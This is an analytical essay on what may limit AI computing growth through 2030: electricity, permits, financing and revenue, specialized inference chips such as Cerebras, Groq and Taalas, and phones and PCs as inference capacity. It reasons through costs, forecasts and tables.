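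AI would need much less power if memory supply limited chip production. The 270 to 490 million H100e possible under the memory forecasts by the end of 2030 would need about 70 to 120 GW at the same rate of efficiency gains. The additions the IEA expects would bring AI's power supply to about 140 GW, enough to run all of these chips. If computing per watt improved only 1.25-fold a year, the same chips would need 120 to 220 GW, and power could run short again. So electricity is most likely to be the limit if chip and memory makers beat their current plans, or if chip efficiency improves more slowly than expected.

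Local opposition is harder to overcome with money, because a developer can't buy a permit that a government refuses to issue. Spencer and Singh cite Data Center Watch's count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At $40–50 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2 to 2.5 GW in three months. Losses at that pace would be significant compared with the roughly 20 GW of new capacity that Patel estimates for the United States in 2026, although developers may build some of the projects later or elsewhere.

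Texas also weakens one of Patel's arguments. In March 2026, five months before Abbott's first order, he named it as a place where developers could "skip a lot of this red tape". His broader point, that developers can choose among 50 states, still holds unless opposition spreads to most of them.

Nuclear power will hardly help before 2030. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But the first of these reactors will probably not start up until around 2030.

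### Building in other countries or in orbit

Companies can also build outside the United States. Patel says data centers are going up much faster than before in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. The Middle East has plans for almost 10 GW, but most of its largest projects are at an early stage, and the war there has made the region riskier.

China has the easiest power supply of any large AI market, because it adds power plants and transmission lines much faster than the United States does, but it is short of advanced chips. Cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies run older, less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. American sites with their own power plants need batteries to smooth the load, because AI servers can raise or lower their power draw by more than half within a second. China makes around 99% of the most common type of these batteries.

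Elon Musk proposes putting data centers in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and developers need no local permits. Patel doubts that this will happen on a large scale before 2030. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs need to be reseated or sent back for repair, which would be far harder in space. Operators would have to test the chips on the ground, take the systems apart and launch them, and a six-month delay would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year life. The satellites would also need expensive laser links to work together on large models. Operators would save on electricity, but that is only a small part of the cost, and they would still need the same scarce chips.

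## The case that demand and money set the limit

Companies build AI capacity only if they expect someone to pay for its output. On this view, a lack of revenue and credit will slow the build-out before a shortage of chip factories or power plants does.

Both leading AI developers have already run into this limit. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign computing deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, then agreed once it had raised more. Anthropic signed fewer contracts than it could have because it feared going bankrupt if revenue fell short. When demand for its models then jumped, it had to look for capacity at short notice.

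### What a gigawatt has to earn

A data center costs about $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, expects a similar cost of up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Foxconn's figure is based on a price of $9.1 million per rack, which matches the estimate from the bank Bernstein. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million per rack (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*), which would lower Foxconn's total to about $42 billion.

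To compare these costs with a yearly rent, Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* spreads them over the equipment's life with a standard formula:

*yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here r is the yearly return investors require and n is the asset's life in years. If investors require 10%, and the hardware lasts five years and the rest fifteen, the hardware costs $7.9 billion a year and the rest $1.8 billion. Adding Foxconn's electricity bill brings the total to about $11 billion a year, near the bottom of the $10–13 billion that a gigawatt rents for. The table varies the two most important assumptions.

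| Hardware life | Required return | Yearly cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | $10.0 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $11.1 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $15.2 billion |
| 5 years | 17.5% | $13.5 billion |

Estimates of how long the hardware will last differ. Google expects its servers to last six years and Patel assumes five, while the investor Michael Burry, by Patel's account, argues for three years or less. If Burry is right, current rents don't cover the cost of the chips.

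Patel agrees that rents would fall quickly if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 once Rubin is common, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But chips are scarce, so an old chip's rent depends on what its output is worth. An H100 produces more tokens with GPT-5.4 than it did with GPT-4, and the tokens are more valuable. Rents support him so far. Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in 2026. Owners who plan on a long life for their chips are still assuming the shortage will last.

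### The revenue that 100 or 300 GW would need

An AI company's revenue has to cover more than computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure and nearly broke even, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At the same ratio, a gigawatt that costs $11 billion a year needs about $20 billion a year in revenue.

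A stock of 100 GW in 2030 is within the range that the memory forecasts allow, while 300 GW is close to what growth of 2.25 times a year would need. The growth rates below start from combined revenue of $131 billion a year for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly gave investors a figure of $50 billion that month (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

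| | 100 GW | 300 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the capacity | $1.1 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Revenue growth needed to match that cost | 1.7 times a year | 2.2 times a year |
| Yearly revenue needed at Anthropic's ratio | $2.0 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Revenue growth needed to reach that revenue | 2.0 times a year | 2.6 times a year |

The table makes the task look harder than it is. It leaves out other companies' AI revenue, and much of the world's AI hardware earns money in other ways, such as being used to select the posts and ads Meta's users see. The gigawatts in earlier sections also cover whole facilities, while Epoch AI's cost is per gigawatt of servers. Adjusting for this lowers the dollar figures by about a fifth.

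Recent growth has been much faster than the table requires. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its quarterly growth fell from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold growth a year. Sustaining even the slower rate in the table for four years would be hard. Revenue of $6 trillion would be over 5% of today's world output, so AI companies would have to earn money from a large share of all paid work.

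The research firm Gartner doesn't expect revenue to grow that fast. It forecasts that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026). At $44 billion per gigawatt, $7 trillion would build about 160 GW. Comparing spending and revenue over the same period is somewhat unfair, because a data center that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. But revenue also has to pay for electricity and staff, so if Gartner is right, many builders will lose money.

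### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a fixed model and context length, was growing about 3.4-fold a year. It compared this with two proxies for demand, both growing about tenfold a year. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together were processing about 5 billion.

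Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens software engineers might use. There are about 30 million engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Meta's employees were using about 1 million output tokens each per day, while Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily matched these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce with 128,000-token inputs.

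These proxies are weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The totals combine input and output tokens from both small and large models, and Google's includes search summaries, which a small model can write cheaply. Apple's $300 is a spending limit, so actual spending may be far lower. Prices also changed over the period. If people use ten times as many tokens partly because tokens have become cheaper, demand at a constant price has grown less than tenfold.

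A later figure suggests slower growth. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site ynet. That is about 530 million per second, less than half of Google's earlier total, so the new figure must cover fewer uses. By this measure, demand is growing only slightly faster than supply.

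Rationing is stronger evidence of a shortage than token counts. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. It told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Google says it can't meet all the demand for its data centers. But OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. It would have little reason to cut prices if it were short of capacity for those models, unless they had become cheaper to run.

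### How broad the demand is

Much of the growth comes from existing customers spending more. Anthropic reported that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900, and that over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Some customers could cut back quickly. Meta, one of the largest, wants to use more of its own models. A Capgemini study found that 59% of executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models as AI costs exceed their budgets. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own computing commitments run for years.

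Adoption across the wider economy could take much longer. Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder of Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need ten to twenty years to redesign their operations around AI. Chips bought in 2027 will be worn out or obsolete long before a transition of that length is over.

So far, the gains are clearest for companies that sell computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon Web Services. AI's effect on their other businesses is less favorable. Google's search revenue grew 12% that quarter, down from 19% in the first quarter, partly because people who see an AI summary rarely click on links, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Meta says its Muse model is expensive to run and is counting on cost efficiency improving more than tenfold within a year to make it profitable.

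### Who pays for the build-out

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald puts their full-year guidance at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The 2026 total is approximate because he counts Microsoft's $170 billion toward 2026, while 聯合新聞網 reports that figure for the year to June 2027. Bank of America expects large cloud companies to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026), though its estimate may cover more companies than these four.

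A rise in spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be a 37% increase, about half the recent pace. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power, deliveries would grow about 1.8-fold, less than the 2.25-fold growth in Dean's forecast. Rising memory prices could reduce that further. Morgan Stanley attributes $2 million of each Vera Rubin rack's price to memory, up 435% in a year, so part of the extra spending goes to higher memory prices rather than more capacity.

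Spending at today's level would be enough to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, but not 300 GW. Starting from roughly 50 GW at the end of 2026, builders would need to spend about $550 billion a year to reach 100 GW and $2.75 trillion a year to reach 300 GW. Replacing the hardware installed by the end of 2025 would add about $200 billion a year to either figure. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) already puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railroads at their peak.

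The four companies can't finance much more growth from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Bank of America expects the cloud companies it covers to have a combined shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. When the four companies reported their results in October, their combined market value fell by $900 billion in a day.

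Borrowing has become harder for some builders. Mills reports that worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that the interest premium on data center projects' bonds rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points over three months, compared with only 0.15 points for the four largest cloud companies. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5%. At that required return, a gigawatt costs $13.5 billion a year, more than the top of the rental range.

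CoreWeave responded by ruling out more unsecured borrowing through 2027 at such yields. It expected to pay 7–7.5% on its next loan, which would be secured by Nvidia chips and cover over 90% of the related spending. So lenders will still finance chips at affordable rates, as long as they can seize the chips if the borrower defaults.

AI developers' spending commitments have grown even faster than their revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That equals OpenAI's reported annualized revenue in October. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's contracts at about $800 billion and estimates that the five largest will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October was about a fifth less than that yearly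 cost.

Shareholders have covered much of the risk so far. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each for $79 billion, and it was raising another $26 billion privately (Anthropic, 2026). The combined $105 billion could rent over 9 GW for a year. Anthropic's suppliers still depend on lenders, and the company warned investors that these suppliers might deliver capacity late or not at all if credit became scarce or more expensive.

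### What would happen in a bust

A fall in orders wouldn't immediately slow the growth of the installed stock, because chips already in production would keep entering service for about seven months. Many contracts bind buyers for longer than that. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments in September 2026, and Anthropic can't easily cancel its main contracts with Google, Amazon or Broadcom.

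Suppose vendors deliver 40 million H100e in 2027, largely because customers have already ordered them, and only 20 million a year after that. Before retirements, the total sold would rise from 50 million at the end of 2026 to 150 million by the end of 2030. Even if deliveries stopped after 2027, the total would be 90 million.

Owners would also keep most existing chips running. Once they have paid for a gigawatt of capacity, they save little by switching it off, since electricity is only about $1.3 billion of the $11 billion yearly cost. Rents could fall by more than three quarters and still cover the electricity. Gartner expects over 80% of specialized AI cloud companies to stop operating independently by 2030, but their creditors or buyers would take over the chips. A bust would therefore make inference cheaper for several years, even though the stock of chips would grow more slowly.

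### What would happen if AI could do most jobs

Demand could instead grow fast enough to pay for almost any amount of capacity. Patel's interviewer imagines an H100 that does the work of a human professional and earns $100,000 or more a year, and says it would pay for itself in a couple of months. At $1.40 an hour, an H100 costs about $61,000 over five years, so earning that back at $100,000 a year would take a little over seven months, which would still be a very high return.

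That calculation assumes that the price of the work stays the same. With millions of such workers, competition would push the price down, probably to little more than the cost of running them, unless chips remained scarce. The work might still be worth far more in total than today's AI revenue. Epoch AI argues that leading developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power each year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, because capital spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion.

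Rents for old chips would give an early sign of whether demand was holding up. They should fall before a bust, as customers let contracts expire, and keep rising if AI workers were creating their own demand. Another measure is Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing. It rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 but fell in the third, to about $1.60 if computing costs rose by the reported $5 billion. One quarter doesn't prove much, because Anthropic buys capacity before it has the customers to fill it. Early in 2027, Anthropic will be free to end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120 billion, on 90 days' notice. Canceling it without finding other capacity would be a clear sign of weak demand.

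Capital spending is harder to interpret because late deliveries can look like weaker demand. Microsoft spent $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the $50 billion it had planned, and said suppliers had delivered computing capacity late.

### Safety pauses and regulation

There is little sign that safety concerns reduced chip orders in 2026. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model for security reasons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Yet between the end of June and its S-1 filing in late October, the company signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments for computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless its rivals do too. An agreement among all the leading companies to slow down could reduce orders much more, and Fitzgerald makes an exception for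 such an agreement in his $1 trillion forecast.

Local opposition and permits have affected financing more directly. American banks now check whether a data center has permits and local support before they lend, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the American capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of the capacity planned for 2028. Late openings also make borrowing more expensive. When power line delays pushed one Chicago data center's opening into 2028, S&P downgraded the developer's bonds.

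## Chips built for inference and what they change

Forecasts in H100 equivalents (H100e) could understate how fast serving capacity will grow, because chips designed only for inference may produce more tokens from the same silicon, memory and power. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, these chips help the leading AI company run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power. Each copy thinks at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second.

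That comes to roughly one H100e per copy and 670 tokens per second from each. GPUs already produce similar totals. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks can produce about 2,300 output tokens per second per H100e with 8,000-token inputs and about 60 with 128,000-token inputs. But the racks divide that output among many users. According to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), each user gets only about 100 tokens per second in realistic use.

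A specialized chip can generate tokens faster for one user, produce more tokens per chip, or produce more tokens per unit of whatever input is scarce. Vendors mostly advertise speed for one user, but increasing it usually reduces total output. Comparing tokens per chip can also mislead, since one company's "chip" is an entire wafer. Only producing more tokens per unit of the scarce input raises the world's total capacity. Depending on which earlier argument is right, that input could be HBM, packaging, advanced wafers, power or money.

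### Memory on the processor itself

SRAM is memory made of transistors on the same die as the arithmetic units. It is much faster than HBM but takes far more silicon per bit, so GPUs use only a little of it. Cerebras and Groq chips store weights and contexts mainly in SRAM.

Cerebras makes a whole 5-nanometer wafer into one processor, the WSE-3, and uses half of its area for SRAM. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the SRAM holds 44 gigabytes and has a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 36 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 rack. But 44 gigabytes is little more than the 36 gigabytes in a single stack of HBM, and Nvidia's B300 has eight of these stacks.

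Kimi K2.6, the model in the earlier examples, has 500 gigabytes of weights:

*500 GB ÷ 44 GB = 11.4, so at least 12 wafers*

Twelve wafers leave 28 gigabytes for contexts, enough for 100 users with 8,000 tokens each or six users with 128,000. Larger models need many more wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers to offer contexts of a million tokens and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer system would cost over $20 million and draw 1 megawatt.

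Newer manufacturing processes won't solve this, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's move from 7 to 5 nanometers raised SRAM capacity only from 40 to 44 gigabytes per wafer, and the standard 3-nanometer process offers no further gain. The CS-4, which Cerebras unveiled in August 2026, uses the same wafer design at twice the clock speed.

### Wafers and tokens compared with an HBM system

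Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 of Cerebras's previous systems, the one-wafer CS-3, cost as much as five GB300 racks. The two options also use about the same amount of advanced silicon, with 24 wafers in the CS-3s and about 25 in the racks. A GB300 rack has 144 large processor dies, and a wafer has room for about 60, so each rack needs at least 2.4 wafers. Five wafers per rack is a reasonable estimate after allowing for defective dies. Epoch AI's totals for 2025 imply a similar figure of five and a half, based on about 33 H100e per logic wafer.

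The table compares the two options running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts. It covers decode only.

| | 24 CS-3 systems | 5 GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 24 | about 25 |
| Main memory | 1.06 TB of SRAM | 103 TB of HBM |
| Contexts that fit beside the weights | 124 | about 22,500 |
| Assumed speed per user | 750 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second |
| Users served at that speed | 124 | about 1,370 |
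| Total output | 93,000 tokens per second | 137,000 tokens per second |
| Power | about 0.6 MW | 0.6–0.7 MW |

For Cerebras, the calculation assumes the speed that Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reports for serving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GB300s, it uses 30% of rated bandwidth, the share Epoch AI found in benchmarks. At 100 tokens per second, each pass can last 10 milliseconds, enough time for a rack to read its weights and 274 contexts.

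The GB300 racks produce about 1.5 times as many tokens from the same number of logic wafers. Context length doesn't change this ratio, because longer contexts reduce the number of users by the same proportion on both systems. The true gap is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that contexts fill all the spare SRAM and are always generating tokens. In practice, moving a context on or off the wafers takes several milliseconds, which makes it harder to keep the wafers busy. The GB300s, by contrast, can keep thousands of paused agents in HBM.

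The CS-4 could reverse the result. At twice the speed, 24 of its wafers would produce 186,000 tokens per second on the same assumptions. But each wafer would draw nearly twice the power, and Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement in performance per watt, so the CS-4 would help much more where wafers are scarce than where power is. It will also compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which improves on the GB300 by a similar factor.

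Avoiding HBM therefore shifts much of the burden to logic factories. The shift is most extreme for storage, since matching the memory of one GB300 rack would take 470 Cerebras wafers. Nor does Cerebras avoid DRAM entirely. Each CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for storing contexts, and Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the system's component cost from $350,000 to $450,000 after memory prices rose. The 144 terabytes for 24 systems take as much wafer area as 36 to 48 terabytes of HBM, over a third of what the five GB300 racks hold. (The Nvidia racks also have some ordinary DRAM.)

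### SRAM chips working alongside GPUs

Groq's LP30 chip has even less memory, with 500 megabytes of SRAM compared with 288 gigabytes of HBM on Nvidia's Rubin GPU, 3DTested reports. A rack of 256 LP30s, which Nvidia sells as the Groq 3 LPX, holds 128 gigabytes, so Kimi K2.6 would need four racks for its weights alone. Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion in December 2025 to license its technology and hire most of its staff, and now combines Groq's chips with its own GPUs.

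*Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) explains how the GPUs and Groq chips divide the work. Each layer of a model has an attention step, which reads the context cache, and a feed-forward step, which uses most of the weights. The GPUs store the caches, handle attention and send the intermediate results to the Groq chips. The Groq chips store the feed-forward weights, run the feed-forward step and return the output. This exchange repeats for every layer and every token.

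This saves the GPUs from rereading those weights on each pass. In the GB300 example, at 100 tokens per second, a rack that did not have to read any weights could serve 386 users instead of 274, or 41% more. At 300 tokens per second, each pass is so short that reading the weights takes up most of it, and eliminating those reads would raise the number of users from 17 to about 129. These figures ignore communication delays and the weights that stay on the GPUs, but they show why the pairing helps most at high speeds. The pairing produces more tokens per unit of HBM, so it can raise a memory ceiling.

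Nvidia's own results follow the same pattern. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that performance improves up to fivefold at the highest speeds, but total throughput efficiency falls as the system relies more on Groq chips. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000-token contexts, four times as fast as the nearest alternative, according to Nvidia. That test used Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to fit in a single LPX rack, so it is weak evidence for Nvidia's claim, quoted on SemiWiki, of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models.

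The LP30 is more likely than most specialized chips to add to world capacity. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometer process that is less constrained than TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, and it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging, so Nvidia can build LP30s without building fewer GPUs. But Patel and colleagues report that the next chip, the LP40, will move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process and use a form of CoWoS, so this advantage may last only one generation.

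### Prefill chips with cheaper memory

A chip that does only prefill needs less memory bandwidth, so it can use cheaper memory. In September 2025, Nvidia announced one, the Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7, the type of DRAM found in graphics cards. Using GDDR7 for prefill would save HBM for decode. But according to Deloitte, a rack of such chips needs 370 kilowatts, almost three times as much as the same supplier's training version.

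Nvidia has since turned to Groq's chips. Its representatives said, when asked about the CPX, that the company was focusing on speeding up decode. ServeTheHome concludes that the CPX has become an afterthought.

Buying separate chips for prefill and decode also carries a risk, because it fixes the ratio between them for the life of the equipment while workloads keep changing. Reasoning models increased decode, and coding agents then reduced prefill by reusing cached contexts. GPUs can switch between the two stages, so a fleet of separate chips has to be considerably more efficient to make up for the time some of them are underused.

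### Custom chips from the large AI companies

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are by far the largest alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. Many custom chips handle training as well as inference, and most of the large ones depend on the same inputs as GPUs. Google's TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, or about 83 gigabytes per H100e. Nvidia's B200 racks have about 74 gigabytes per H100e and its B300 racks about 115, so switching to TPUs doesn't save much memory.

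Google and Amazon already compete with Nvidia for CoWoS and HBM, so if either gets a larger share, another designer gets less. But custom chips can raise capacity if money is the limit, because a company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and can buy more hardware with the same budget.

Much of the planned growth is still only under contract. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed deals for 26 GW of computing, including 10 GW of its Broadcom chip, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). The chip had not yet shipped in volume.

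Deloitte predicts that sales of inference-optimized chips will rise from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $50 billion in 2026, or about a fifth of a combined market that includes at least $200 billion of general AI chips. Deloitte estimated the 2025 figure itself because companies don't publish these sales, and its category includes chips from Google and Amazon. Deloitte also predicts that inference will make up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, citing a World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, who runs SambaNova, a maker of inference chips.

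TrendForce expects shipments of cloud companies' custom chips to grow 44.6% in 2026 and GPU shipments to grow 16.1%, 3DTested reports. Neither forecast extends to 2030. If custom chips made up 30% of shipments in 2025 and these growth rates held for five years, their share would reach 56% in 2030, but one year's growth rates are a poor basis for such a projection. Even a majority share wouldn't by itself mean more total capacity if custom chips needed the same wafers and memory as GPUs.

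### Chips with a model built in

The most specialized inference chips encode a model's weights in their transistors. Taalas, a Toronto startup that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, makes chips of this kind. Its first test chip, the HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and is made with TSMC's older 6-nanometer process, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* reports that the HC1 produced over 16,000 tokens per second for one user.

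The HC1 has an area of 815 square millimeters, according to Jon Peddie Research, and holds a model with eight billion parameters. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips, or about two wafers if every die worked. Cerebras needs 12 wafers, and they are made on a process that is harder to get. But contexts would still need memory, and no one has shown that the HC1 design works across 125 chips.

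Each chip can also run only the model built into it. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) says Taalas can go from a model to a chip design in two months. Even so, if developers replaced the model every year, the chips would be useful for one year instead of five, and factories would have to make five times as many to maintain capacity.

Hardwired chips may be better suited to small models that change less often. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Patel and colleagues say this usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass. A hardwired draft model could make the guesses very quickly and leave the GPUs' memory bandwidth for checking them. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs but hasn't said it will use the technology for draft models.

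### Do these chips compete for the same inputs?

The main objection to expecting more capacity from specialized chips is that they use the same wafers, packaging and power as GPUs. This objection applies to some designs much more than others.

| Chip | HBM | CoWoS or similar | Logic process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium 3 | Yes | Yes | TSMC 3 nm |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | TSMC 5 nm |
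| Groq LP30 | No | No | Samsung 4 nm |
| Groq LP40 | No | Yes | TSMC 3 nm |
| Taalas HC1 | No | No | TSMC 6 nm |

Every design in the table needs electricity. Cerebras's wafers come from the same family of manufacturing processes as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. As GPUs move to 3 nanometers, they will free only the older production lines that TSMC doesn't convert to the newer process.

Current volumes are too small to change the totals much. Cerebras expects 2026 revenue of $880–890 million and 600 MW of data center capacity in operation or under contract by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. That capacity is a little over 1% of the roughly 50 GW that AI may use at the end of 2026. OpenAI has committed to 750 MW of Cerebras capacity through 2028 and can expand that to 2 GW. Cerebras plans to raise its manufacturing capacity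 more than tenfold in 2026 (Cerebras, 2026). Nvidia says the LPX is in full production but gives no volumes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) cites supply-chain reports that LPX racks are shipping ahead of schedule.

Cerebras would need to grow enormously to have a large effect by 2030. Supplying a tenth of a 140 GW stock would take up to 320,000 CS-4 wafers, about four-fifths as many logic wafers as the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. Production of Groq's chips might grow faster using Samsung's spare capacity, but only alongside GPUs that need HBM.

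Buyers may also prefer speed to volume. According to Xie and colleagues, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it advertised as 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on that version in April 2026. On GPUs, faster responses greatly reduce total output. In the earlier example, raising response speed from 100 to 300 tokens per second cuts a GB300 rack's output from about 27,000 to 5,000 tokens per second. SRAM chips reduce that loss, but operators may use the improvement to sell faster responses instead of serving more users.

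## Phones, PCs and other devices as inference capacity

People own billions of phones and PCs, many of which have a neural processor (NPU), a part of the chip built for AI arithmetic. If these devices could run the same models as data centers, shortages of HBM, fabs and grid connections would matter much less.

GSMA Intelligence's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* rates a top phone's NPU at over 40 TOPS (trillion operations per second) and Nvidia's H200 at 4,000. It argues that if every smartphone had such an NPU, phones would have ten times the AI computing capacity of some future generation of data centers. Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centres report* (2025) proposes moving inference to billions of devices. It estimates that by 2030 the shortfall in inference capacity will equal 130% of all the data center capacity currently planned. Even if that estimate is right,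 it doesn't show that phones could fill the gap.

### How large the reserve is

Phone makers have sold about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so if a phone lasts four years, roughly five billion are in use. At 40 TOPS each, they would together have 200 billion TOPS. One H100e is about 2,000 TOPS (the 4,000 for the H200 assumes a feature that skips zeros), so the phones would equal 100 million H100e. That is twice the extrapolated total for accelerators sold by the end of 2026, but well below the 270 million H100e in the low memory case for 2030.

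GSMA Intelligence acknowledges that very few phones have such a fast NPU, so the table separates premium phones from the rest to give a more realistic count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026) finds that Apple sells over 70% of phones priced at $600 or more. Apple ships about 250 million iPhones a year, which suggests that about 350 million premium phones are sold annually, or a billion in three years. For PCs, Deloitte cites a Gartner forecast that models with AI chips would reach 31% of the market by the end of 2025. The number of gaming graphics cards and most of the typical speeds are rough assumptions.

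| | In use | Each device | Total arithmetic | Total memory | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium phones | 1 billion | 40 TOPS, 10 GB, 60 GB/s | 20 million H100e | 10,000 PB | 60 EB/s |
| Other phones | 4 billion | 5 TOPS, 6 GB, 20 GB/s | 10 million H100e | 24,000 PB | 80 EB/s |
| PCs with an NPU | 250 million | 40 TOPS, 16 GB, 120 GB/s | 5 million H100e | 4,000 PB | 30 EB/s |
| Gaming graphics cards | 150 million | 150 TOPS, 8 GB, 300 GB/s | 11 million H100e | 1,200 PB | 45 EB/s |
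| All devices | | | about 45 million H100e | about 39,000 PB | about 215 EB/s |
| Accelerators sold by end-2026 | | | about 50 million H100e | 5,000 PB | about 160 EB/s |

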